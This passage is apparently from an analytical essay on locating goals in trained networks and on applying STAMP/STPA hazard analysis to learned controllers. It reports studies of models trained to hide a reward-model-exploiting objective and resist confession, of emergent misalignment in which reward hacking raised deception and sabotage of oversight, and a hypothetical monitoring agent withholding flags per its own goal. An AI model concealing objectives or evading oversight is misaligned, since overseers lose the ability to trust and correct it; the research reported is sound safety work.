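| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied between probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The comparison for boxes is therefore rather weak in the first layer, but there is little doubt about the result in the third.

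*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", which each represent movement in one or more directions. A high activation at a square means the player or a box will leave that square in one of those directions. Clearing the memory in the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

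The network's weights start short path segments at the boxes and at the targets, then extend them one square at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points. They also strengthened the weights that extend paths, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

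Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, with a learned value function. The activations resemble values, since they spread outwards from targets and determine which path the network takes. But the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, and the activations don't reflect the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter path only because the two ends of that path meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. No separate part of the network scores finished plans, so whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how explicit the objective has to be.

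These experiments provide strong evidence that the network represents plans, but a plan isn't a final goal. In every successful intervention by Bush and colleagues, the boxes still ended up on the targets. A few of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled mainly record where the targets are, but editing those would again change a belief. The preference for putting boxes on targets seems to lie in the fixed weights that start paths at the targets. An engineer could test this by rewriting those weights to start paths at another kind of object and checking whether the network then pushed boxes to it just as skilfully.

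### Language models with a hidden objective

Researchers usually can't list a language model's likely goals in advance, as they can for a network in a maze or a puzzle, so some have trained a model to have a particular objective and asked others to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated it, according to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*.

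Anthropic later repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights are public. The training began with invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that the resulting model withstands attempts to expose it through conversation, and cites tests of how its behaviour generalised as evidence that it has internalised the objective. Such tests support attributing a goal to the model, but they don't establish that the network represents that goal internally.

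Automated investigators have had limited success. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent that could chat with the original model, analyse data and use interpretability tools identified the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They trained 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, into separate models, using either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run.

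With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. Another language model wrote varied openings, and the investigated model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the models trained on documents, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference with models trained on conversations.

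These audits mostly test whether someone can name an unwanted tendency, and naming it through conversation doesn't show how the network stores it. Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make the model reveal the behaviour, so they were not attempting the second half of the test. A failed audit is also hard to interpret. They found that the investigating agent could overlook or misread good evidence from a tool, so the information may be readable even when the agent misses it.

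### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Another line of research began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code and unexpectedly found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues later saw a similar effect after reward hacking. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models to give bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

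Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary, here of 2.1 million. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by finding the texts that activate it most strongly. The team compared GPT-4o's activations on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 features that had become more active. They then added each feature to the activations to see whether it produced misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

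The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in its average activation separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from the aligned ones. This activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code.

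Researchers can therefore read and alter the feature, with effects in both directions. The evidence that competence survives the edits is weaker than in Sokoban. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of each edit so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, but a coherent answer need not be skilful. It is also doubtful that the feature encodes a goal. A goal specifies an outcome, whereas a persona is a type of character, who might suggest a bank robbery to one user and a dangerous dive to another.

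A persona might be a kind of belief. A model trained to continue human writing has to infer who is speaking, and the feature is most active when the speaker is a villain. Adding the feature may therefore act much like a false belief that a villain is answering the question. In that case, an analyst could place the fault in the process model. If the feature changes which answers the model selects without changing what it infers about the speaker, the fault belongs to the control algorithm. The steering experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, much as observing landings couldn't distinguish the mistaken brake controller from the lenient one.

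Retraining the model that had learned to write insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead cut them to 0.5%, but a model retrained this way was more likely to keep writing insecure code than one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another subject mainly suppresses the wider misbehaviour without reversing what the model originally learned.

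They also found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce the same broad malice. Fine-tuning on ordinary human writing produced broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Later studies support the role of personas but differ on the mechanism. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction nearly restored their normal behavior. In a set of a million web documents, the ones the researchers linked to these features included stories about villains and domination.

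A feature found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might only describe a change that has some other cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this weakness by identifying a small set of persona directions before any harmful training and comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. This makes it more plausible that harmful training draws on something the model already had.

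*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. To separate the two explanations, it proposes repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to preserve its original answers for a range of characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, the shift towards a harmful character wouldn't depend on this damage.

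### Utilities inferred from choices

Goals might also show up as stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. There were 500 outcomes in all. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome *x*, with a mean μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*) that allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

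*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

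A common objection is that such choices depend on the wording. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that the order and labels of the options, and even minor formatting, can change a model's answer. To deal with order, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This prevents a bias towards one position from looking like a preference, but it can also hide the bias. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between every pair of outcomes, although its answers did not depend on the outcomes.

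*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the coherence they found persisted through many superficial changes, including translation into seven languages, different phrasing and new option labels. But it argues that the context in which a model is deployed reshapes its preferences, which is a more serious problem for treating one fitted utility function as the model's goal.

The evidence also depends on how preferences are measured. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences between hypothetical outcomes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated preferences with the choices they make in concrete situations, and tests whether these choices shift when the framing changes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues, who found substantial differences between stated and revealed preferences, and Rozen and colleagues, who found that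 the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how the values were elicited.

A newer replication found the same consistency, but also reason to doubt its importance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never below 88.9%. In behavioural experiments, however, the researchers found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that even the largest models named their highest-utility option in only a little over 60% of open-ended questions.

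A fitted utility function is an attributed goal that predicts further choices of the same kind well. Mazeika and colleagues also offer some evidence of a represented goal, since linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' hidden states, more accurately in larger models. But a probe can pick up information that accompanies the cause of a behavior without being the cause, as Taufeeque and colleagues found with earlier probes of the Sokoban network. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's utilities by retraining it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. However, retraining can alter weights throughout a model, so this result doesn't show that the hidden states the probes read caused the choices.

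### A component, a direction or a context

The states that researchers have located most precisely in these experiments are the least like final goals. They are activations that represent where a piece of cheese is or the next push of a box, which are beliefs about the world or steps towards an end. It is harder to locate what makes the maze network prefer cheese to the corner. Mini and colleagues describe its goals as redundant and distributed, so removing one component might leave the behaviour intact.

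In language models, the best candidates are directions in the activations of a whole layer. These directions may be consistent across models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. But Wang and colleagues found that no single feature accounted for all the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without reducing its factual accuracy, whereas a feature related to sarcasm could cause factual errors.

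A direction also has different effects in different contexts. The maze network pursued the cheese more readily when it was close by. Sheshadri and colleagues used a prompt to give their models the identity of a fictional assistant, and the invented documents had attributed the hidden behaviour to that assistant. Removing the prompt might greatly reduce the behaviour even though the weights were the same, so an analyst looking for the source of such behaviour would have to examine the weights and the prompt together.

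## Does STAMP require control algorithms that are designed and inspectable?

An analyst who finds no goal inside a network can still conclude by elimination that its control algorithm is at fault. For the imagined overrun, the analyst would report that the network registered a wet runway but braked lightly because of something in its weights. A sceptic could object that this locates the fault without explaining it.

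The objection has three premises:

1. A loss scenario must trace an unsafe control action to the flaw that produced it.
2. To trace it to a flaw in the control algorithm, the analyst needs a description of the algorithm in which someone could point to the flaw.
3. A trained network comes with weights but no such description.

If all three are true, a trained network might still fit the definition of a control algorithm, but classifying it as one would be useless. Diagnosing any trained network with an "inadequate control algorithm", or calling its misalignment a flaw in the algorithm, would add no information.

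### What counts as an algorithm in STAMP

STAMP's texts don't support the claim that a control algorithm must be designed by engineers, which would rule out trained networks. In her 2011 book, Leveson uses the word "algorithms" both for the procedures that engineers design for hardware controllers and for those that human controllers use. She writes that a human's algorithm depends on initial training, the procedures the operator receives, and feedback and experimentation over time. The written procedures are therefore only one influence on the algorithm, which is the way the operator ends up making decisions. Nobody needs to have designed it or be able to write it down.

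Later diagrams use several labels for this part of the controller. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, analyses an accident at Warsaw in which an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. The aircraft's software was designed to block reverse thrust in flight. Partly because the aircraft hydroplaned on landing, the software's process model showed that it was still in the air, so the software blocked the pilots' command for reverse thrust. Leveson draws a process model for both the pilot and the software, but she labels the other box "Decision Making" for the pilot and "Control Algorithm" for the software. Her general diagram combines the two labels. Thomas (2020) defines the control algorithm by what it does, which is to determine control actions, and a rule learned in training can do that.

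Leveson does require engineers to document the assumptions behind the original safety analysis, because they need to retrieve them to update a control algorithm effectively. For example, pacemaker designers originally assumed that every patient would be an adult who lay quietly in a doctor's office while someone programmed the device. That analysis needed revising when children began to receive pacemakers. For the brake network, the record would include the fact that all the simulated runways were dry. Its developers could keep this record without knowing how the network selects a brake pressure.

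Leveson's slides mention machine learning as an example of new technology to which STPA could be extended. She lists this under new research, which suggests that she considers the extension unfinished, but she doesn't say which part of the method would have to change. *The Safety of Autonomy* similarly argues that existing safety engineering processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

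### How far an analyst can get without looking inside

The controller doesn't need to exist during STPA's first three steps, and Leveson and Thomas see it as an advantage that analysts can begin while a system is still an early concept. The sceptic's objection therefore applies only to the fourth step, writing loss scenarios.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) presents a more formal version of this step, in response to the complaint that it felt ad hoc. Thomas sorts scenarios into four classes by the inputs and outputs of each part of the control loop. The table applies these classes to the brake network, which should brake heavily on a wet runway.

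| Class of scenario | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The readings correctly show a wet runway | The network commands light braking |
| Unsafe feedback | The runway is wet | The readings do not adequately show this |
| Unsafe control execution | The network commands heavy braking | The brakes receive a command for light braking |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The brakes receive a command for heavy braking | The brakes apply light pressure anyway |

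An analyst can write all four scenarios without knowing how the network works. Unsafe controller behaviour covers both the controller that registers the water but brakes lightly and the one that records a dry runway despite a correct sensor reading.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) looks for solutions before he asks what happened inside the controller. He tells analysts to work out more detailed scenarios if they have not found a solution by then. In one of his scenarios for the Mars lander, the touchdown signal correctly shows that the craft is in the air, but the computer shuts down the engines anyway. Engineers could add a mechanical device that prevents a shutdown before landing, or require the software to prevent one unless there is an active landing indication. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this requirement, which contributed to the crash.

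For the brake network, engineers could put a short conventional program between the network and the brakes. Whenever the spray sensor detected water and the aircraft was above a certain speed, the program would raise any command below a minimum pressure. This would work for both the lenient and the mistaken controller because the program would get its information from the sensor, not the network. Engineers can therefore derive a good safety measure from a loss scenario that doesn't identify the flaw inside the controller, so the sceptic's first premise is too strong.

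This kind of protection requires someone to specify, from outside the controller, which actions are unsafe. That is fairly easy for brake pressure. For the agent that manages a company's files, a filter could block the deletion of any file without a verified backup, but a filter that catches every harmful answer to a customer would be much harder to write. Where no adequate protection exists, the cautious choice is not to use such a controller. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that conservative techniques, including keeping software out of critical functions, helped prevent nuclear catastrophe. She was writing about software in general, but her reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a controller whose rules nobody wrote.

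### Asking why the controller made the decision

If the analysts need a more detailed scenario, they ask why the controller would make the unsafe decision. Thomas's simpler method is to ask people who know the system. In one real project, they suggested causes in under 15 minutes, for example that the controller was designed to fall back on a default in some conditions and ignore certain inputs. The brake network's developers could explain its sensors, reward function and training, but they couldn't explain its choice of brake pressure this way, because they never wrote a rule for it.

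Thomas's more rigorous method uses a generic model of a controller. The controller interprets feedback to update its process model, and a part labelled "Decision Making (Control Algorithm)" selects the actions. The model also includes the controller's responsibilities and its current state, such as its operating mode. Analysts ask what in each of these parts, or in the controller's inputs, could explain the unsafe action.

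Thomas's model has a separate place for responsibilities and gives "desired end states" as an example of them, so it provides the heading for the goal condition that the *Handbook*'s list lacked. An analyst using this model could record the brake network's preference for a smooth ride under responsibilities, without calling it a flaw in the control algorithm.

Thomas distinguishes between responsibilities that are fixed in the algorithm's design, those selected while the system operates, and those that the controller itself develops and changes. A goal that a network acquired in training doesn't quite fit any of these, because it stays fixed once the weights are fixed, but nobody designed it. Thomas describes fixed responsibilities as embedded in the algorithm's design, so even his model doesn't completely separate the goal from the algorithm.

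His method also shows that the second premise requires more than hazard analysis needs. Before an accident, an analyst only has to think of flaws that could produce the unsafe action, not show that the controller has them. "The network learned to favour comfort" is a reasonable entry in such an analysis, and engineers can respond by testing wet landings or by adding the program that enforces a minimum pressure. After an accident, investigators want to know which flaw was responsible, so a list of possibilities may not be enough.

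A description of the algorithm can be very useful even before an accident. An engineer can read ordinary code and rule out many of the possible flaws, but an analyst working with a network may be unable to rule any out and have to look for protection that covers them all.

A description can also suggest more specific repairs. In another of Thomas's scenarios, the lander's thruster controller is designed to stop using the touchdown signal after any fault during the descent. Engineers who knew this could let the controller recover from the fault, accept agreement between two of the three sensors, or use the radar altimeter as a backup. If they knew only that the controller had not used a correct signal, they could still prevent the shutdown mechanically, but they would have little reason to think of these repairs.

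### The comparison with human controllers

Pilots don't come with a description of how they make decisions either, and analysts have always used STAMP for systems with human controllers. The sceptic must therefore explain why lacking such a description makes the diagnosis empty for a network but not for a pilot.

Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which analysts explained pilots' behaviour without inspecting their thought processes. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals didn't break in the real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the way a real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the simulator's software to provide the missing feedback, rather than retraining the pilots or strengthening the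 pedals.

Engineers could investigate a network in the same way, by comparing two environments in which it behaves differently and looking for the input that explains the difference. They could do this more precisely with a network than with a pilot, because they can replay a recorded landing and change a single sensor reading, whereas a pilot who repeated a landing would remember the first attempt.

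Much of STAMP's advice about people concerns their surroundings. Leveson writes in *Safety-III* that people usually vary their performance for good reasons, and that engineers should design the system so that this variation isn't hazardous. In hospitals, for example, tubes for medicine, oxygen and food can have connectors that don't fit one another. This prevents a dangerous connection whether a nurse is tired, distracted or following a bad procedure. The same approach could limit the harm from a network's unexplained decisions.

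The comparison with people is less reassuring if STAMP models them poorly. *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020) calls it too simplistic to model people with a control algorithm and a process model like any other controller, and asks how this would account for workarounds that depart from documented procedures. Leveson allows for human control algorithms becoming unsafe through natural adaptation, so an analyst can record a workaround as a change in the algorithm, but that doesn't explain why people adopted it. The comparison shows that STAMP doesn't require an inspectable algorithm, but it doesn't guarantee that STAMP will explain either kind of controller well.

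People and networks also differ in what an analyst can learn by questioning them. Investigators can interview a pilot, and although the pilot's memory may be wrong, they can compare the account with cockpit recordings and with what other pilots say. The brake network can't answer questions. A language model can, but its answer may have little to do with how it selected the action.

Investigators also share much of a pilot's psychology. They can normally assume that the pilot didn't want to overrun the runway, and they know from experience how fatigue or surprise affects people. In the simulator case, Leveson and Thomas note that a driver can feel the same small movement when parking a car, which makes the pilots' behaviour easy to understand. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer needs such assumptions to infer a goal from behaviour. An observer of a network has to take these assumptions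 from the training record.

Speed affects how well people can supervise the controller. In the earlier example, an aircraft landing at 60 metres per second could stop within 900 metres by slowing at 2 metres per second squared. If the network doesn't brake at all and the crew take five seconds to notice and intervene, the aircraft has travelled 300 metres. To stop in the remaining 600 metres, it must slow at 3 metres per second squared, which a wet runway may not allow. A human co-pilot can make mistakes just as suddenly, but a network that issues many commands every second gives the crew less chance to check each one.

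Networks also differ from pilots because they can be copied exactly. Suppose that each of two pilots misjudges one wet landing in 100. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same landing only once in 10,000. Their errors won't be fully independent, since they may have had the same training. But two copies of a deterministic network that receive the same readings always make the same choice, so the second copy provides no protection against a flaw in the first. Exact copying also helps investigators, because anything they learn about one copy applies to the copies on every other aircraft.

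### Inspecting the training process

Another reply to the sceptic is that engineers still design a learned algorithm, though indirectly, through training. Leveson says that control loops enforce safety constraints during design and development as well as operation. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, likewise observe that AI can be both a controller and a controlled process that people develop and train. In the training loop, the developers are the controller and the network is the controlled process. They choose the data and the reward function, decide when to stop training, and approve the network for use. Their feedback comes from tests. People wrote many of the procedures for this work, so an analyst can read them and interview the people who followed them.

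The developers also have a process model, which consists of their beliefs about the network and about their own work. Leveson illustrates mistaken beliefs about one's own work with the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and its Milstar satellite. A data tape for the attitude control software contained a typing error. Everyone involved thought someone else was testing the software with the actual tape, but nobody was. Developers could similarly release an unsafe brake network if the team that built the simulator wrongly assumed that another team would test wet runways.

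Leveson also cites the principle that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. If all the test landings are on dry runways, even careful developers can't detect light braking on wet ones, and more dry landings wouldn't help much. In *Safety-III*, Leveson warns that continued success makes people more confident that a practice is safe, although it may be safe only in the conditions they have already met.

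The training loop can also explain a failure that surprised its developers. When MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on programming tasks where cheating earned reward, it also learned to attempt sabotage. Before such experiments, many competent developers might have believed that training on these tasks would affect only programming. Their model of how training changes a network would have been inadequate.

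*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) outlines a broader programme of this kind. Engineers define the conditions in which the system should operate, and they collect data for particular scenarios. During operation, they look for near misses and departures from those conditions, and they keep redesigning the system in response. An analyst could examine each of these activities as a control loop with its own feedback and possible flaws.

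These loops can explain why developers produced a network with a dangerous flaw and didn't notice it, but they often can't explain which flaw the network has. For example, the arrangement of the CoinRun training levels explains why the agents could learn to ignore the coin, but not why they did so instead of learning to reach it.

Similarly, suppose developers train two brake networks with the same procedure and data but different random starting weights, and both brake too lightly on wet runways. One doesn't register the water, while the other registers it but doesn't brake harder. Training with more wet landings would probably correct both, so the developers may not need to know which flaw each network has. An airline that wanted a quicker repair would need to know, because a clearer signal from the runway sensor could help only the first network.

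Moving the analysis to the training loop also changes what the analyst diagnoses. If the developers approved the network after inadequate tests, their own decision-making was inadequate, whether or not anyone can describe the network's. Both diagnoses can appear in the same report, since an analyst using STAMP expects flaws at several levels of control. But fully explaining the developers' mistakes does not explain how the network set the brake pressure. Barrett and colleagues leave much of this open, as they concentrate on systems in operation and state that their framework does not attempt to address alignment.

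### What the weights leave out

The sceptic's third premise, that a trained network comes without a description, is true only for some kinds of description. The weights and the code that runs them describe the network completely, in that anyone with a copy can calculate its response to any input. No investigator has such a complete description of a pilot. But the weights don't provide a shorter description with meaningful parts, such as a stored belief that the runway is dry or a rule that sets the pressure for a wet one.

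Researchers can sometimes work out such a description after training, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they explained how the Sokoban network builds its planned paths. Their account doesn't cover everything the network does, but a safety analyst could still use it. If the network pushed a box into a corner, the analyst could check whether it had extended a path wrongly or failed to respond to a wall.

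A loss scenario may need even less. Thomas asks why the controller would make one particular decision, and an engineer may be able to answer that without understanding the rest of the network. For the brake network, the earlier test of overwriting "dry" with "wet" might be enough, provided the engineer could find the state that records the runway's condition. If the network then braked harder, the engineer could investigate how that state became wrong.

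Large language models are much harder to describe in this way. Wang and colleagues found no single feature behind all of GPT-4o's misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent access to models' activations, but this helped it investigate only some of them. Skilled people might have learned more from the same tools, but an analyst can't currently assume that someone will be able to explain a particular unsafe action by a large model, even with full access to its weights.

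Some language models also write out their reasoning before they act, which an analyst can examine. The analyst can test whether the reasoning affects the action by changing a step and letting the model continue. If the file-storage agent had written that an archive was a duplicate, the analyst could replace this with a statement that it was the only copy. If the agent then kept the archive, the statement probably affected its decision. If it deleted the archive anyway, the analyst would have to look for the reason in the prompt, the saved notes or the model's activations.

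## How published hazard analyses treat learned controllers

Analysts have applied STPA, or methods adapted from it, to neural networks that fly drones, brake cars and set insulin doses. Their work shows how people analyze a controller when they can't read its control algorithm as an engineer reads code.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 earlier papers on systems with machine-learning components, most often autonomous road vehicles. All 31 covered the system in operation, and only two also covered its development. None broke a system into parts smaller than whole components, so a network was a single box in the control structure.

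Qi and colleagues analyse a car's automatic emergency brakes. Rismani and colleagues adapt STPA into a method they call PHASE and include an insulin pump among their three cases. Barrett and colleagues (December 2025) analyse a hypothetical chat-monitoring system at an intelligence agency. In *RL-STPA* (2026), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues adapt STPA to reinforcement learning and try it on a simulated delivery drone.

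| System | Controller in the analysis | What the analysts examine |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brakes | The braking network and, during training, its developers | Stages of training and layers of the network |
| Insulin pump | The network that sets doses and, in another diagram, its developer | Sensors, pump, reward function and training |
| Chat monitoring | Human overseers | The overseers' decisions and their beliefs about the AI |
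| Delivery drone | The network that flies the drone | Test flights, divided by phase of the mission |

### Who counts as the controller

The choice of controller determines whose faults can count as an inadequate control algorithm. Barrett and colleagues limit their analysis to a loop in which people control a system that contains an AI. They exclude automated AI controllers, although they mention in their background section that an AI controller may pursue objectives consistent with its "learned goals". Their scenarios for an inadequate control algorithm therefore concern people and institutions. Regulators may supply poor safety constraints or none, and an organisation may relax good constraints because no accident has happened yet. People may be too slow to supervise a fast AI. Operators may recognise that they should shut a system down but refuse because they depend on it, for example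 for revenue.

In the shutdown scenario, the operators' process model is accurate, since they know what they should do. They fail to do it because they want something else more. Barrett and colleagues therefore place a competing aim in the control algorithm when the controller is human.

The analysis uses a control loop in which the AI is not a controller, so the AI has no control algorithm in which to put a goal. The analysis instead places an AI's competing aim under the controlled process, in scenarios where the AI complies with control actions only when they suit its own goals. It also treats the aim as a source of error in the human controller's process model, for instance when the controller believes that the AI pursues one objective but training has produced a mesa-optimiser with another.

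In an example from Barrett and colleagues, an agency's AI agent reads chat conversations and flags possible bomb plots. The developers trained the agent to value privacy highly, so it doesn't flag some conversations because that would identify the participants, and the agency overlooks serious threats. Barrett and colleagues attribute this to inadequate operation of the controlled process and to the flawed process model of the overseers, who don't understand what the privacy goal implies.

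Suppose the overseers then discover the problem but keep using the agent because they have no replacement. Their process model is now correct, so under the same scheme the human fault is in their control algorithm, as a case of dependency, although the agent hasn't changed. The overseers' original false belief was a cause of the missed threats, and better sampling of unflagged chats might have corrected it, but that belief doesn't explain how the agent decides which conversations to flag.

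This loop suits an organisation that operates an AI but cannot retrain it. Barrett and colleagues list actions such an organisation could take, including changing the system prompt, adding safeguards to the interface and shutting the system down. Since they set alignment aside, it would be unfair to expect a full account of the agent's goals. But their loop alone gives an analyst no control algorithm in which to record that the agent understood a conversation correctly and still withheld the flag.

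One entry in their example comes close to describing the agent's own decision-making. When an overseer adds a keyword, the change interacts unpredictably with patterns the agent has learned, and the agent becomes less accurate. They list this under an inadequate control algorithm, meaning the algorithm of the human who made the change. They mention the inscrutability of the AI's decisions, but give human failure to recognise the AI's capabilities as the underlying factor.

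A workplace rule can also determine whether a trained model is a controller. Rismani and colleagues studied a linear regression model that Dutch researchers are developing to warn physicians when a premature baby may have late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. If physicians may ignore the warning, it is feedback to them. If their hospital requires them to follow it, the warning system is their controller. The same fault in the model could therefore be inadequate feedback in one hospital and an inadequate control algorithm in another. Rismani and colleagues classify a deficiency in the model's training as an inadequate control algorithm, so in at least one published analysis, a learned rule can be an inadequate control algorithm.

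### What analysts do when they can't read the algorithm

Senczyszyn and colleagues consider conventional STPA unsuitable for a network trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that the logic behind any one control action is spread across the network, and that examining all its possible states and actions at once would be intractable. They therefore divide the mission into phases instead of modelling a control structure, and look for loss scenarios by changing the conditions in each phase and observing what happens.

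Their simulated drone must carry a package through a forest, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. They trained it on the whole mission for 20 million time steps with PPO, the method used for the CoinRun agents. They then divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, in which the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a point on the other side.

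With a single tree and no wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 flights. Its success rate stayed at 100% in a wind of 2.25 metres per second, then fell to 95% at 4.5, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%.

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can find statistical correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited causal understanding of the network's decisions. They understate their evidence about wind. They set the wind themselves in the simulation, so the large fall in success is good evidence that it caused failures, but they don't know how. The network may have misjudged its drift, or judged it correctly and chosen a poor correction. It may also have commanded a suitable correction that the motors couldn't deliver, in which case the control algorithm was not at fault.

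They attribute most of the failures to an unsafe control action, in which the network applies obstacle avoidance with the wrong magnitude. This is not yet a loss scenario, because it doesn't explain why the magnitude was wrong. Saying that the drone hit a tree because it avoided the tree too weakly, for example, only redescribes the event.

The success rates also leave out violations of the minimum separation, the first hazard on Senczyszyn and colleagues' list. The drone broke the minimum separation even with one tree and no wind, although all those flights counted as successes. In STPA, a hazard is unacceptable whether or not a collision follows. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, including winds of up to 4.5 metres per second.

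The evidence for that limit is thin. The paper doesn't give the number of flights at 4.5 metres per second. If there were 20, as in the conditions whose flight paths are plotted, a 95% success rate means that one flight failed. A drone with a true failure rate of one in five would have at most one failure in about 7% of such tests.

A wind limit also requires a person or program to measure the wind and keep the drone on the ground when it is too strong. A conventional control structure would include that person or program as a controller, and the analyst would examine its feedback and unsafe actions. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that such limits can inform run-time monitoring, but they include no such controller in the drone study. Testing each phase separately may also miss problems between phases, for example if the drone reaches the trees faster than it does in the isolated test. Thomas's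 method shows that analysts can keep the control structure without knowing how a controller works, so Senczyszyn and colleagues could have used one alongside their flight tests. The tests do measure how quickly performance declines as the wind rises, which a diagram can't.

Qi and colleagues instead extend the control structure into the network. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing the simulated environment, training the network and evaluating it, and then represents the network's layers. For the emergency brakes, they list an oversized kernel as an unsafe control action. The kernel is the window that a convolutional layer moves across its input, and an oversized one may lose detail that the network needs.

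An engineer might be able to fix the problem by changing the size of the kernel. But a large kernel is a design choice that might explain an unsafe brake command, so it would fit better in a loss scenario than among the control actions. The layers also don't correspond to the functions an analyst wants to separate, since one layer may help both to recognise a pedestrian and to choose a braking force. Leveson and Thomas's distinction between functions and physical components applies here too.

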